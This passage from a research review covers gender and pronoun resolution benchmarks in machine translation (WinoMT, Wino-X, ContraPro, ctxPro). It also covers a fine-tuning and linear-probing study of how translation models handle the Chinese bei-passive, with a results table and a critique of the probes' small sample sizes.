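Poliak and colleagues' example about the hungry child is different, because "she" determines the form of a noun earlier in the sentence. WinoMT tests this with 3,888 sentences. In "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful", the housekeeper should be feminine in the translation, and changing "she" to "he" should make the housekeeper masculine. The comparison matters because a translator that makes every housekeeper feminine gets the first version right without using the pronoun. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) applies WinoMT to OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART.

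Large language models learn from far more text than parallel translations provide, including text about trophies and suitcases. Emelin and Sennrich also tested the language model XLM-R by having it choose which of two nouns fills a gap in sentences like these. The larger version, with about 550 million parameters, chose correctly 59% to 63% of the time without further training. Choosing between *er* and *sie* takes the same knowledge plus the gender of two German nouns. Today's language models are far larger, so they should do better on Wino-X than the 2021 translators, though direct scores are hard to find. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests this, since reasoning step by step can let a model work out the referent before it translates.

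*Translate With Care* (2025) tests language models on sentences where common sense should determine which of two named people a genderless pronoun refers to. In one example, Mary is a doctor, James is a teacher, and one of them probably enjoys helping the sick. The intended answer is Mary, but nothing in the sentence rules out James. A model could choose Mary by associating doctors with patients, a weaker inference than the trophy sentence requires.

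Contrastive tests are still used. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) uses ContraPro, a similar set for French, and an adapted version of a third set, ctxPro. The original ctxPro has the model write a translation, then checks whether it contains the expected word. This method avoids the limit that Müller and colleagues described and also works for commercial language models whose probabilities aren't available.

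### Chinese passives before and after fine-tuning

*Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (Ma, Pastells and colleagues, October 2025) measured both what a probe can detect and what the translator does. It examined the Chinese passive with the marker *bei*, which mostly describes unpleasant events, whereas English passives are usually neutral. A translator should therefore avoid *bei* for "I was praised by my teacher", but Google Translate and ChatGPT 4 both used it.

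The researchers selected 900 English passives from fiction with their published Chinese translations. In 476 of them, the event was unfavourable and the human translator had used *bei*. In the other 424, the human translator had used the active voice. They fine-tuned OPUS-MT, NLLB and mBART50 on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on 124 others. Their accuracies imply that the models used *bei* this often, in percent:

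| Model | Unfavourable events, before → after | Other events, before → after | Difference, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 75.4 → 81.5 | 89.8 → 74.6 | −14.4 → 6.9 |
| NLLB | 69.2 → 78.5 | 64.4 → 40.7 | 4.8 → 37.8 |
| mBART50 | 81.5 → 84.6 | 64.4 → 49.2 | 17.1 → 35.4 |

Before fine-tuning, NLLB used *bei* almost as often for neutral and pleasant events as for unpleasant ones. Afterwards, it distinguished them much better. Its use of *bei* for unpleasant events rose, so the improvement didn't come simply from using *bei* less. The change carried over to Spanish sources, although the fine-tuning data contained only English ones. NLLB correctly avoided *bei* for 59.3% of the Spanish test sentences about neutral and pleasant events, up from 28.8%.

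Ma and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each layer to predict whether the Chinese translation should be active or passive. In the encoders of NLLB and mBART50, deeper layers gave higher accuracy. Fine-tuning made little difference to the accuracy of the encoder probes for NLLB and OPUS-MT, but raised the average by about 3% for mBART50. It also raised the accuracy of the decoder probes for NLLB and mBART50 by about 4.5%.

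Fine-tuning therefore changed NLLB's translations a good deal but barely changed the probe's results on its encoder. The natural explanation is that the encoder already distinguished pleasant from unpleasant events, and fine-tuning mainly taught the decoder to use the distinction. If so, the original model encoded information that a probe could detect but that the model hardly used in translation.

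The probing data are too small to settle this. Ma and colleagues had 225 sentences for the probes and kept 20% for testing, or about 45 sentences. Each test sentence therefore changes the accuracy by 2.2 points, and at 75% accuracy the standard error would be about 6.5 points. Averaging over twelve layers helps little, because every layer is tested on the same sentences. The probes could have missed a real change in the encoder, and the gains in the decoder could be due to chance.

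A researcher could test the explanation more directly by finding the direction that separates the two kinds of event in NLLB's encoder and projecting it out of both the original and the fine-tuned model. If the decoder learned to use the distinction during fine-tuning, removing the direction should hardly affect the original model's use of *bei* but should undo much of the fine-tuned model's improvement.
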